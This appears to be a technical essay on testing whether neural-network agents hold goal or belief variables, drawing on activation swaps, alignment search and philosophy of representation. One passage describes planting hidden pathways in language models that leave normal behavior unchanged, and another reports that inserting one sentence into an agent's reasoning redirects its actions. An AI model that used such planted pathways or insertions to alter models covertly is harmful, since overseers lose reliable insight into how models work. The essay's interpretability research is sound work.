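The test needs two controls. First, without any swap, the agent should take the short route when it has the blue key, and the long route when it has no key and the maze contains no blue one. Otherwise its route isn't evidence of which keys it believes it has. Second, the experimenter should try the swap in a maze where the blue lock leads to a dead end. If the agent still heads for the lock, the swap may have made it seek blue locks, which is another change in what it wants.

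If the agent heads for the lock in the first maze but not in the second, that would be good evidence that the swap changed what the agent believes has been done. If it takes the long route, that would be weaker evidence that the swap changed what it wants, because the agent can still see that the corner of the screen is empty and may rely on that when dealing with locks. The level may also record only that the blue key has gone from the maze, and not that the agent has it.

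The experimenter can use the display in the corner to test this second possibility, either by drawing a blue key there while leaving the real one in the maze, or by removing the key from the maze and leaving the corner empty. If the average level rises in the first case, it tracks what the agent holds, and if it rises in the second, it tracks what is left to collect. The negative patches over unvisited parts of the maze make the second result seem more likely.

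Using averages from a real run would also reduce a problem that the researchers raise. They caution that the offset pushes the network into states outside its normal range and may not work through the mechanism that normally selects a target. When they set a single location in a channel to a chosen value, most of the edits that redirected the agent needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. They consider the experiment with zeroed regions stronger evidence, because the network produces zeros by itself.

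An increase of 4.8 is not extreme for a channel whose average rises by 11.8 over an episode, but the offset raises every channel by that amount at every position, whether or not that channel normally rises. The results with negative offsets also fit poorly with the idea that the level simply records progress. If a higher level means the agent has collected more, lowering it at the start should leave the agent seeking the blue key. But with an offset of −5.8, the agent went for the red key 52% of the time. The researchers suggest that the values may somehow wrap around, but they are not sure. In an earlier layer, a positive offset of just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time.

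## When one variable both describes and directs

In the Heist agent, strongly negative patches lie over the places that still hold something to collect, and the agent goes to them. The network may not have separate belief and goal states here, since a single state in a simple system can both represent where things are and direct behavior.

### A hen calls her chicks

A hen that finds food makes a special call, and her chicks run over and eat. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) translates the call as both "here's food now" and "come here now and eat!". She names such signals after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

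Both translations depend on why hens still make the call and chicks still respond to it. The call directs the chicks because its job is to bring them to food, and it also describes because it can do that only when there is food. The two roles can fail separately. For example, a chick may come to a call that is false because there is no food, or stay where it is when the call is true.

Millikan denies that the call is just a belief and a desire joined together. Beliefs and desires guide action only in combination, so an animal that has them must be able to reason from ends to means. She assumes that the chick needs no such reasoning, because the call directly makes it run to wherever the call comes from. She expects separate beliefs and desires to have evolved later, as more specialized versions of states like this one.

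Honeybees are a closer parallel to the maze network. A returning bee's dance shows where nectar is, and there is evidence that it makes other bees mark the place on a mental map. If a bee only uses the mark to fly there and collect the nectar, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation. The mouse's cheese-tracking channels also mark a place on something like a map, and the network's only output is a move. On this view, the commenter who called channel 55 a belief and the researchers who called it part of the mouse's motivation each described half of the same state.

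Millikan thinks human intentions also have two roles. Someone's intention to travel on Friday guides what they do that day, and it lets them predict that they will be away, so they don't arrange a meeting. The intention describes and directs the same thing, whereas the hen's call describes food and directs running.

### One signal, two translations

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game that shows why the two translations are hard to separate. The world is in state A or state B. A sender sees which it is and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both players get the same payoff:

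| | Receiver does act A | Receiver does act B |
|---|---|---|
| World is in state A | 1 | 0 |
| World is in state B | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the players use a red flag for state A and a blue flag for state B, and the receiver always responds with the matching act. The red flag can then be translated equally well as "the state is A" or "do act A". Swapping the flags doesn't show which translation is right, because a receiver who sees red instead of blue will do act A on either one.

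Lewis suggested telling reports from commands by asking which player has to deliberate, as Huttegger (2007) explains in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*. A signal is a report if the sender passes on what it sees and the receiver has to work out what to do, a command if the sender works out what to do and the receiver just does it, and neutral if both descriptions fit. Vervet monkeys may use both reports and commands. Their snake alarm makes other monkeys stand up and look around, so they still have to decide how to respond, while their leopard alarm usually sends them straight up a tree.

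Huttegger built this idea into a game where each player also chooses whether to deliberate. In state A, the players score only if the sender deliberates and the receiver performs act A without deliberating. In state B, only the receiver should deliberate. State A might be a predator close by, when the receiver has no time to think, and state B a predator far away, when it does. In simulations where successful strategies spread, every population came to use a command for state A and a report for state B.

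Huttegger then relaxed the rules so that players who chose the right act still earned half the payoff if the wrong player had deliberated. About 80% of populations still ended up with one command and one report. In the rest, the same player deliberated every time, which makes both signals commands or both reports by Lewis's test. If it makes no difference who deliberates, the game is the same as Lewis's original, and the distinction between commands and reports has no meaning.

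Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that each signal in Huttegger's model still corresponds perfectly to one state and one act (discussed in Chen 2025, *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*). An experimenter who swapped the signals would therefore see the same acts whichever signal was the command.

Zollman's own game has two receivers who have to do different things. Suppose Kim should go left and Lee right in state A, and the reverse in state B. The sender could shout "red" to both in state A and "blue" to both in state B, and each receiver would have to know which way to go in each state. The word is then a report, because it identifies the state but not the act. Or the sender could shout "red" to whoever should go left and "blue" to whoever should go right. Someone then hears "red" in both states, so the word identifies only the act, which makes it a command.

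If we watched only Kim, we couldn't tell these arrangements apart, because in state A Kim would hear "red" and go left under both. We can see the difference only by comparing two users of the same signal. This is another reason to test a network's variable in more than one task.

### What the receiver still has to find out

In Chen's game, the receiver can check a fact that the sender can't see. The sender's signal has two parts. In the arrangements that interest Chen, one part conveys a different fact, and the other shows whether that fact is enough to determine the right act. If it is, the receiver can act at once, and Chen calls the signal imperative. If not, the receiver must also check the fact that the sender can't see, and Chen calls the signal indicative.

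Simulated players could learn this tidy code, but they did so in only about a third of the runs in which they learned to coordinate perfectly in one of the ways Chen studied. In the others, at least one part of the signal did not correspond to any single fact. For example, the players might use the same part when two facts were both true and when both were false. A well-trained network therefore may not keep its variables separate.

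However, having to consult something else doesn't show that a signal is a report, because a goal also leaves the agent with facts to check. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, gives the example of someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner. They might go to a shop, ask a neighbor or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. Ward argues that a state which shapes what a system does is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviors, so a nerve cell that can only make a muscle contract is just a trigger.

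Lewis's test seems to point the other way, since it links commands to automatic responses. We can reconcile the two by asking what stays the same when circumstances change. The person's intention is still to get an ingredient for dinner, and the facts determine how. A belief that the shop is open can lead to different outcomes, depending on what the person wants. So for a network, we need to ask whether the agent combines the variable with different facts to pursue one outcome, or with different aims.

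### Shea's account and its critics

Nicholas Shea defines the two roles by how they help a system succeed (*Descriptive and Directive Representation*, 2018). A success here is an outcome that the system produces reliably and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has reinforced. A state has the directive content "produce *C*" if its producing *C* helps explain how the system achieves such outcomes. It has the descriptive content "*C* obtains" if the fact that *C* obtains helps explain how the system achieves them, and the explanation doesn't depend on the state having produced *C*.

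A state can meet both conditions. When you raise your arm, a motor command makes it go up. Other parts of the motor system use the same command to tense muscles in your legs and pelvis, before any feedback arrives, so that you don't lose your balance. The command both directs the arm to rise and describes it as about to be up. In a network with this structure, an experimenter could copy the command into the balancing system alone. If the legs brace while the arm stays down, the balancing system uses the command as information about the arm.

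Shea also shows how flexibility separates the roles of describing and directing. In a brain circuit that Mante and colleagues described in 2013, an animal chooses left or right by either the color or the motion of a display, depending on the context. One state describes both color and motion, a second describes which of them will earn the reward, and a third directs the choice. None of them has both roles. But someone could reasonably call the second state a goal, such as "choose by color", instead of a belief about rewards, so finding separate states doesn't settle what to call them.

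In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga criticizes the family of theories that includes Shea's, and names an earlier paper by Shea among those that accept Millikan's dual states. Artiga argues that if some representations have both descriptive and directive content, they all do. Even a belief must lead to some range of behaviors, however wide, so it would have the directive content "do this, or that, or that". The dual category would then no longer distinguish simple systems from others.

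Shea replies that such a long list of alternatives does not explain how the system succeeds. This seems right, partly because "approach the cheese, avoid it or say where it is" predicts no particular result when we swap the variable's value, whereas "go to this square" does. An experimenter should call a variable directive only if that label predicts a definite result.

The disagreement with Ward is harder to resolve. Shea considers a similar requirement, that a directive state must achieve its outcome in various ways, and rejects it because it would exclude many motor commands. Ward accepts that scientists would have to stop calling many such states representations. Whichever view is right, varying the walls and the starting point is also useful because a variable that produces the same move everywhere may be only a trigger.

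Shea also warns against basing the distinction on causes and effects alone. A swap shows what a state causes, but on Shea's account we also need to know why the system came to use that state. For the mouse, that history supports both roles. The network earned reward by reaching the cheese, so going to the marked place helped only because the cheese was there.

### Swaps that would support "both"

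Suppose an agent moves through a maze with instructions to fetch either the cheese or the bell. In the base run, the instructions name the bell, which is in the south, and the cheese is in the east. In the source run, the instructions name the cheese, which is in the north. The experimenter checks what sets the variable and then copies its value from the source run into the base run.

| Variable | Moving the cheese in the source run | Changing the source instructions to the bell | After the swap, the base agent goes |
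|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the cheese's location | changes it | leaves it the same | south, to the bell |
| Goal variable | leaves it the same | changes it | east, to the cheese |
| Target-location variable | changes it | changes it | north |
| Dual variable | changes it | leaves it the same | north |

A dual variable depends on the facts, as a belief does, but the agent uses it as a destination. Identifying one requires evidence of both properties. The swap alone is not enough, because swapping a target-location variable also sends the agent north, even though that variable changes with the instructions.

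An agent controlled entirely by a dual variable would ignore the instruction to fetch the bell, so it would head east to the cheese even without a swap. The experimenter therefore needs to check that the agent can follow such instructions. If it can, something other than the dual variable must be able to control its route.

Two kinds of added flexibility would separate the roles:

- **Several aims use the same state.** If the agent also uses the state that marks the cheese to avoid it or report where it is, the state's role is descriptive, and something else has to supply the aim.
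- **One aim uses several facts.** If one state keeps the agent seeking the cheese while the layout changes, that state's role is directive, and other states have to supply the facts.

A dual state can also lead to different moves from different starting points, as a bee's does when the wind changes. The experimenter therefore needs to test whether the location and the aim can each be changed without changing the other.

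Even then, the same cells may switch roles. Rats have place cells, which fire when the rat is at a particular location. Shea suggests that a rat might also activate the cell for the next place on its route and move to reduce the difference between that place and its current one. The cell would describe the rat's location at one moment and direct its movement at another. If an experimenter took a cell's activity from when it marked a target and copied it into a run where the cell marked the rat's position, the result could look like a dual variable. The source and base values should therefore come from the same stage of the task.

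### Is "both" an answer?

A skeptic could say that calling a variable "both" only means we don't know which it is. That is a fair complaint about the maze experiments, because their swaps never changed the mouse's aim on its own. The results are equally consistent with a dual state and with a belief combined with a permanent desire for cheese.

The mouse also fits Millikan's example less well than the chick does. It sometimes preferred the top-right corner to a borrowed location, so something in the network must affect how much weight the marked place gets relative to the corner. The channels could still both describe and direct, while the corner also attracts the mouse, but they don't lead directly to action as the hen's call does.

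When an experimenter has varied both the facts and the aims, labeling a variable "both" is more informative than labeling it "undecided". If the variable is both a belief and a goal, a new instruction will not change what the agent does with the marked location. Nor will anyone find two separate places to edit, one that changes only where the agent believes the cheese is and another that changes only whether the agent wants it. Finding two such places would show that the label is wrong. An engineer who removed the variable would remove the information and the attraction together, and could not keep one without rebuilding part of the network.

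The verdict applies only to the agent as currently trained. More training could teach the mouse to avoid cheese on request while the same channels still marked the cheese's location. Those channels would then only describe where the cheese is, even if their activations had not changed, because later layers would use them both to seek cheese and to avoid it.

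## Carrying out the swap and reading weak or mixed results

The predictions for belief, goal, target-location and dual variables are useful only if the experimenter knows which activations to copy. Mini and colleagues found the cheese-tracking channels by eye, but in most networks the experimenter has to search with an optimizer. An optimizer set up to find a goal variable may produce one even if the network doesn't have one.

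### Fitting the alignment map

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others developed, is a common search method. It learns a rotation of a layer's activations that puts one variable of the high-level model on a few of the rotated coordinates. The swap then copies only those coordinates, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network encodes the layout in their sum and the want in their difference. The neurons are at 3 and 1 in the base run (sum 4, difference 2) and at 2 and 4 in the source run (sum 6, difference −2). To copy only the layout, the experimenter sets the neurons to 4 and 2, which gives the source run's sum of 6 and keeps the base run's difference of 2. Copying either neuron alone would change both the layout and the want.

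DAS learns the rotation from examples. For each pair of runs, the high-level model gives the action that should follow the swap, and the optimizer adjusts the rotation until the network's action matches. The network's own weights stay fixed. A test for goals and beliefs would go as follows:

1. **Choose a site**, such as one layer at one word of the input. DAS works on one site at a time, and *PLOT* (2026) notes that finding the right one can mean fitting and evaluating maps at many.
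2. **Fit one map for each rival hypothesis**, with the same number of coordinates and the same training runs. The belief map learns from the actions that the belief hypothesis predicts, and the goal map from those that the goal hypothesis predicts. The want must vary in these runs as well as the layout, or the optimizer has no reason to fit the belief and target-location maps differently.
3. **Fix everything**, including the site, the coordinates, the rotation and the scoring rule.
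4. **Test on new runs**, with mazes and wordings that played no part in the fitting.

A high score on the training runs is weak evidence because the optimizer was set up to raise that score. Choosing the best site is also a form of fitting. If an experimenter tries 40 sites that have no effect, with 50 swaps at each and a 50% chance of a match, the best site will typically score about 65% by luck. On new runs, its score should fall to about 50%.

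A harder test is to fit the belief map on source runs that differ from the base in only the layout or only the want, then try it on held-out sources that differ in both, such as source (1,1) in the cheese-and-bell table. If the map has isolated the belief, the agent should turn as the table predicts for a belief variable.

### What an unrestricted map can find

A rotation is a fairly simple map. The theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved, which matches any algorithm to any network, lets the map be any reversible function. It rests on five conditions:

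- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that a layer's activations identify the whole input, so a complicated enough map can compute any quantity from them and put it on a separate coordinate. The third means that the map can turn each swapped combination into activations that produce the required answer, so the map itself ends up carrying out the algorithm.

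Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. But their experiments show that learning one is often possible. In one task, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the algorithm that first checks each pair scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. With non-linear maps, it scored almost perfectly at every layer, so the scores no longer seemed to show where the network keeps these results. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map scored over 80%.

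The other task used language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. The model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". The two smallest models never learn to do this, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. The perfect scores with random weights mentioned earlier come from this task, although those networks did not meet the theorem's fifth condition.

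This is a serious problem for a test of goals and beliefs. An agent that reads an instruction and a map of the maze has both in its input, so any layer that keeps inputs distinct contains enough information to compute the layout, the goal and the target location. If the mapping from activations to variables is flexible enough, an experimenter could find a goal variable and a belief variable in the same layer, each with a perfect score, and might do so even in an untrained agent. Such scores would not be evidence of what the agent wants or believes.

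The network described earlier stores only the layout and the target location, each on its own coordinate. A non-linear map can compute the want from whether the two agree and output it as a separate variable, but a rotation of the two coordinates cannot. If we draw the four combinations of layout and target location as the corners of a square, the want depends on which diagonal a corner is on, and no single straight axis separates the diagonals.

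### What justifies a restriction

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Results from their largest language model give some support to linear maps. A complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, whereas the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. They find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

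Geiger and colleagues defend restrictions on different grounds. They object that contrived maps, as with the circuit described earlier, may explain little about new inputs. Such maps may also explain little about what the agent will do after more training. A map that uses the network's own way of encoding information is more likely to keep working in both cases than one whose variables are foreign to how the network works.

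On this view, linear maps are justified to the extent that they help predict new behavior. Geiger and colleagues do not claim that networks must encode everything linearly, and they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. They also cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues located variables using only linear maps. Those variables helped predict whether a language model would handle an unusual version of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

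A goal map fitted on instructions to fetch cheese or a bell should also work when the source instructions name a key, and a belief map should work in mazes with different walls. Sutter and colleagues' maps generalized to new examples of the same kind, but their non-linear map did badly when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. The test runs therefore need to differ substantially from the training runs.

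### Right answers by the wrong route

Linear maps can also give misleading results. In the two-neuron example, the swap set the first neuron to 4, although it was 3 in the base run and 2 in the source run. The network may never produce the resulting combination of activations by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, for nearly any shape formed by a network's normal activations, copying some coordinates between enough pairs of runs will eventually produce a point outside that shape.

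Unusual activations created by a swap are sometimes harmless because later layers are unaffected by the difference. In other cases, they activate a unit that is inactive on every normal input, and that unit produces the predicted answer. The swap then appears to confirm a hypothesized mechanism that the network did not use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often a fitted map relies on such hidden pathways. They planted pathways in four language models. These pathways did nothing on the test prompts, so the models' normal behavior did not change. In one task, the model had to continue a phrase about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". When Liu and Chen fitted DAS to the altered models, 81 to 100% of its successful swaps relied mainly on the planted pathways, for three of the four types of pathway. Far fewer relied on the fourth type, in which every unit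 stayed within its normal range.

Measuring how far the swapped activations were from normal ones did not help. In the he-or-she task, successes that used a planted pathway were typically closer to normal than genuine successes. A better check was to hold the units in later layers within the range they show in normal runs with the same answer and see how much of the effect remained. This usually exposed the first three types of pathway but was much less reliable for the fourth, where only the combination of values was unusual.

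Hidden pathways appear to be less of a problem in unaltered models. With standard swaps, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on units outside their normal range. But when Liu and Chen barred the map from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of the remaining successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B relied on such units. These figures may be too low, because the check detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which a planted pathway stayed within the normal range.

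In a goal test, the swap could make the agent head for the bell through an internal pathway it never uses when its instructions name the bell. The same concern applied to the Heist offset. An experimenter should report how unusual the swapped activations are and repeat the swap with later units held to their normal range.

### Three controls

The first control uses a source run in which the variable has the same value as in the base run, as with the reworded instructions described earlier. For a supposed goal variable, the maze can also differ between the runs, and for a supposed belief variable, the aim should differ. If the swap still changes the agent's action, either it disturbs the agent in some general way or the swapped place carries information beyond the supposed variable.

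A second control adds a random change of the same size as the real one. With only two objects to choose between, a disrupted agent may reach the bell half the time, which could look like a change of goal. If the random change sends the agent to the bell as often as the swap does, the direction of the swap has no special connection with wanting the bell. If the swap does so more often, the direction could still encode either a want or a belief, since changing either could redirect the agent.

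The third control copies the whole state at the chosen site to test whether anything there can change the action. It cannot separate goals from beliefs because it copies both. If it fails, the failure of a smaller swap at that site is little evidence about the variable. The source should differ from the base in only one respect. If both the want and the layout differ, the two agents may turn the same way, and even a successful copy of the whole state would not change the action.

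The controls give a scale for judging weak results. Suppose a goal swap sends the agent to the bell in 18% of runs, a swap from a source with the same aim does so in 6%, and copying the whole state does so in 30%. The goal swap accounts for half of the effect available at that site, since 18 − 6 is half of 30 − 6. The low ceiling of 30% suggests that other parts of the network also affect where the agent goes.

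### A gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated an agent's beliefs and values separately and then tried to redirect its actions. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Arghal and colleagues had studied, and it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine text grid. The analysis covers 3,194 decisions.

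To estimate beliefs, they trained probes to decode the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They combined the probes' outputs into a probability for each possible state of the grid. They did this twice, using activations from just before the model's written reasoning and then from the end of it.

They inferred the agent's values from its moves using inverse reinforcement learning. This method assumes that the more an agent values a state, the more likely it is to make a move that leads there. It then finds the values that make the observed moves most probable.

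The belief-action gap measures how much expected value the agent gives up by its choice of move, judged by its own decoded beliefs and inferred values:

*R* = max*₍b₎* E[*v*(*s*, *b*)] − E[*v*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *a* is the move the agent made, *b* is any of the four possible moves, and *v* is the inferred value of the state that a move leads to from state *s*. E is the average over possible states, weighted by the decoded belief. In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, while moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48.

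Averaged over all decisions, the gap was 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 after it. On states absent from the probes' training data, it fell from 0.316 to 0.199. The decoded beliefs also became less precise. On those same states, the probe's best guess at the agent's position was correct 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that a sharper estimate of the state does not explain why the agent's actions became more consistent. But the probe's accuracy may have dropped only because the end of the reasoning is a worse place to read off the agent's position.

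The measure is circular, because the values come from the same kind of behavior they help to explain. An agent that always moved to the right out of habit would appear to value whatever was there, and its gap would be small. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the agent is acting on a want. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall could reflect a change in the values' scale.

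The inferred values were not very accurate either. On new states, they predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Random guessing among the four moves would give 25%. In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, Okcu and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0% by fitting the same kind of model to the best moves instead of the agent's own. The activations evidently contained good information about which states were worth reaching, but the agent's moves did not fully reflect it.

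An experimenter could reduce the circularity by estimating values on one set of tasks and measuring the gap on another. Varying the instructions would be better still, because it would give independent evidence of what the agent was trying to do. The task never changed in this study, so its swaps could not isolate a goal.

### Weak swaps and strong sentences

Okcu and colleagues made their swaps in the last 12 tokens of the model's reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). From the activations there, they could predict fairly well how decided the model was about its next move. They tried to change that move in several ways:

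| Intervention | Effect on the next move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with a particular move | that move in 3.6% of cases |
| Add a random direction of the same size | the intended move in 3.6% of cases |
| Copy a small subspace from another decision | no intended changes |
| Copy the whole 12-token state from another decision | the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases, any change in 25.0% |
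| Skip one component of one layer | any change in up to 29.2% of cases |

The first two rows show why the random control matters. Without it, 3.6% might have looked like a small success.

Copying the whole state changed the move no more often than skipping a component did, so the 25.0% rate by itself could reflect disruption. But about five in six of those changes matched the move from the other decision. A random change would pick that move only about a third of the time, because there are three alternatives to the original. The copied state therefore carried information about which move to make. That information could have been a belief, a destination or the finished decision.

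Changes to the reasoning text had much stronger effects. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the added reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt.

Inserting just one sentence, a statement that the model's second choice was the correct move, was often enough to make the model switch. It always switched when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and it still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

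These results do not show that the model's goals or beliefs are stored in the text. The transplanted reasoning may describe the grid, state a plan and name a move, and the inserted sentence names the move outright. Changing the text can therefore change everything at once, as copying the whole state can.

Two facts also help explain the contrast with the activation swaps. The site was good for reading how decided the model was, which is different from which move it favored. The median piece of reasoning was also 1,480 tokens long, so swapping activations at the last 12 tokens left nearly all of it in place for later layers to use.

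### When a swap fails or half works

Okcu and colleagues warn that their failed swaps do not show that the model ignores the information. They tested only certain layers, directions and subspaces, and they had no steering direction already known to work in this model. A failed goal swap has several possible explanations, most of which the experimenter can check:

- **The runs were unsuitable.** The base and source may have had the same aim, or both aims may have called for the same move.
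- **The site or coordinates were wrong.** Copying the whole state helps to tell which.
- **The network has another copy.** Swapping several sites together can reveal this.
- **Later layers restored the old aim** by consulting the original instructions. The experimenter can repeat the swap at later layers and tokens.

The failure counts against the goal hypothesis only once these explanations look unlikely. The number of swaps also matters. If none of 20 independent swaps works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 swaps, the limit is about 3%. Repeated swaps in the same maze are not independent, so they provide less assurance than the same number of independent swaps.

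The experimenter should break down an intermediate score by type of input. A success rate of 50% could mean that the swap works half the time in mazes of every length, or that it always works in short mazes and never in long ones. In the second case, the network may use different variables for different inputs, and the experimenter should test the hypotheses separately for each group.

Side effects create another difficulty. Suppose a goal swap sends the agent to the bell but also changes its answer about where the cheese is. To avoid Sofia's circular reasoning, the experimenter needs a rule for what counts as a faulty swap. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss one that, roughly, treats any action that sets the chosen variable correctly as an intervention on that variable alone. Any unpredicted side effect then counts against the model. An experimenter who adopts this rule before the test cannot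 later dismiss the changed answer as a faulty swap.

The table below assumes new test runs, a fixed map and an effect clearly larger than in the same-value and random controls.

| Result | What the experimenter can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, although copying the whole state works | The chosen coordinates do not control the action by themselves | The goal or belief may be on other coordinates or in several copies |
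| No effect, and copying the whole state fails too | Very little about the variable | The network may keep it at another site, or not have it |
| Effect on the action only | The place helps to select the action but does not affect the agent's report | It may hold a goal, a target location, a command to move, or a belief that the agent uses only for steering |
| Effect on both the report and the action | The place holds information that the agent uses for both; if the effect on the action also depends on the agent's aim, this supports a belief variable | The place may also hold the want, and the report may not be sincere |
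| Effect only at unnatural values | Someone can push the agent into this behavior | The agent may never use the place this way in normal runs |

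## What stays undetermined after every swap

Suppose an experimenter has found every variable that matters in a network, swapped each one between every pair of runs, and recorded what the agent did each time. It could still be unclear what the agent believes and what it wants. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s, usually using a person called Karl as the example.

### Solving for Karl

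Donald Davidson named radical interpretation in 1973, and David Lewis replied a year later with a different version of the task. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter must work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behavior alone, while Lewis's interpreter may use every physical fact about the person, including what happens in the brain. Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a brain. But someone can know nearly that much about a neural network, so Chalmers suggests a third version, computational interpretation, which starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

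Davidson's interpreter faces trade-offs between what a speaker means and what the speaker believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a speaker who keeps calling emeralds "blue". The speaker may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or may mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson held that nothing in the world settles which reading is correct, and that an interpreter can choose either as long as they stick to it. To get started, the interpreter needs a principle of charity, which for Davidson means treating the speaker as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires are more or less like ours.

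Lewis thought that even an interpreter who can look inside Karl's head needs such a principle, as Elliott (2023) explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*. He began with principles of fit, which connect a state's content to its causal role. A state is an intention to raise one's hand only if it typically makes the hand go up, and a system of beliefs and desires should respond to evidence and cause the actions that it makes rational. Lewis expected these principles to leave the contents of Karl's attitudes badly underdetermined, so he added principles of humanity, which favor some contents over others whatever their causal role. For example, they count against interpreting Karl as having a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

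A swap provides evidence about a variable's causal role, so it helps test whether an assignment of beliefs and goals fits the system. If Lewis was right, even after a complete set of swaps we would still need assumptions about what it is reasonable to believe and want.

### The exact trade-off

When the mouse gave up a nut to enter the tunnel, we learned only about its credence that there was cheese multiplied by the cheese's utility. Even when we know all of an agent's choices, we may be unable to separate the two.

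Suppose the world is in one of two states, and the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each. Act *f* yields 10 units of utility in the first state and nothing in the second. Act *g* yields 6 in the second state and nothing in the first. The expected values are 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the agent chooses *f*. Now suppose its credences are 0.2 and 0.8, and that *f* yields 25 in the first state and *g* yields 3.75 in the second. The expected values are 0.2 × 25 = 5 and 0.8 × 3.75 = 3, the same as before.

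We can do this with any number of states and acts. Pick a positive number *k*(*s*) for each state *s*. Multiply the credence in that state by *k*(*s*), and divide the utility of every outcome *x* in that state by the same number. Then divide all the new credences by their total, *K*, so that they add up to 1:

*p′*(*s*) = *k*(*s*) *p*(*s*) / *K*  and  *u′*(*s*, *x*) = *u*(*s*, *x*) / *k*(*s*)

When we multiply credence by utility, *k*(*s*) cancels. Every act's expected value is therefore its old value divided by *K*, and the ranking of the acts stays the same. In the example, *k* is 0.4 for the first state and 1.6 for the second, and *K* is 1.

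This result comes from work on state-dependent utility, which studies goods whose value depends on the state of the world, such as an umbrella, which is worth more in the rain. The usual way to remove the trade-off is to assume state independence, meaning that a prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose a third act, *h*, pays *f*'s prize in the second state instead of the first, and the agent has no preference between *f* and *h*. If the prize is worth 10 in both states, the agent must consider the states equally likely. Under the rival description, the agent is indifferent only if the prize is worth 25 in the first state and 6.25 in the second, which violates state independence.

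The agent's choices can't confirm this assumption, because both descriptions predict the same choices. The assumption is plausible for a piece of cheese that could be in either arm of a maze, but false for an umbrella.

Giving the agent new evidence doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. A rational agent multiplies its credence in each state by the probability of the evidence given that state, then rescales so the credences sum to 1. This leaves the factors *k*(*s*) unchanged. So an agent that starts with credences of 0.2 and 0.8 will keep making the same choices as one that starts with 0.5 and 0.5, as long as their utilities differ in the matching way.

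### A trilemma for interpreters

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that a radical interpreter cannot rely on existing decision theory to solve this problem. Interpreters have hoped to use its representation theorems, which prove that if someone's preferences obey certain rules, we can deduce credences and utilities that represent those preferences. According to the paper, every existing theorem leaves the credences underdetermined, applies to no real person, or needs information that the interpreter cannot get from the physical facts.

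In Richard Jeffrey's theory, which both Davidson and Lewis drew on, an agent's preferences don't fully determine her credences. Suppose Karla hopes for a successful career together with snow in London, and also for a successful career together with snow in Copenhagen. She may well think one of these outcomes more likely than the other, but we can't tell which from her preferences. With invented numbers, her credences in the London and Copenhagen outcomes might be 0.3 and 0.36, and her utilities 2 and 1. Or her credences might be 0.6 and 0.54, and her utilities 1 and about 0.67. In both cases the products of credence and utility are 0.6 and 0.36, and she prefers the London outcome, but she thinks the Copenhagen outcome more likely in the first case and the London outcome more likely in the second.

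Leonard Savage's theory gives unique credences only for someone with preferences among a vast range of acts. These include constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state of the world. Savage needs them to compare one outcome across states. A later version by Gaifman and Liu needs only two. Even so, if Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must have a preference about an act whose outcome is the same whether or not it does. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that such an act is possible, or that any sensible person would think it was.

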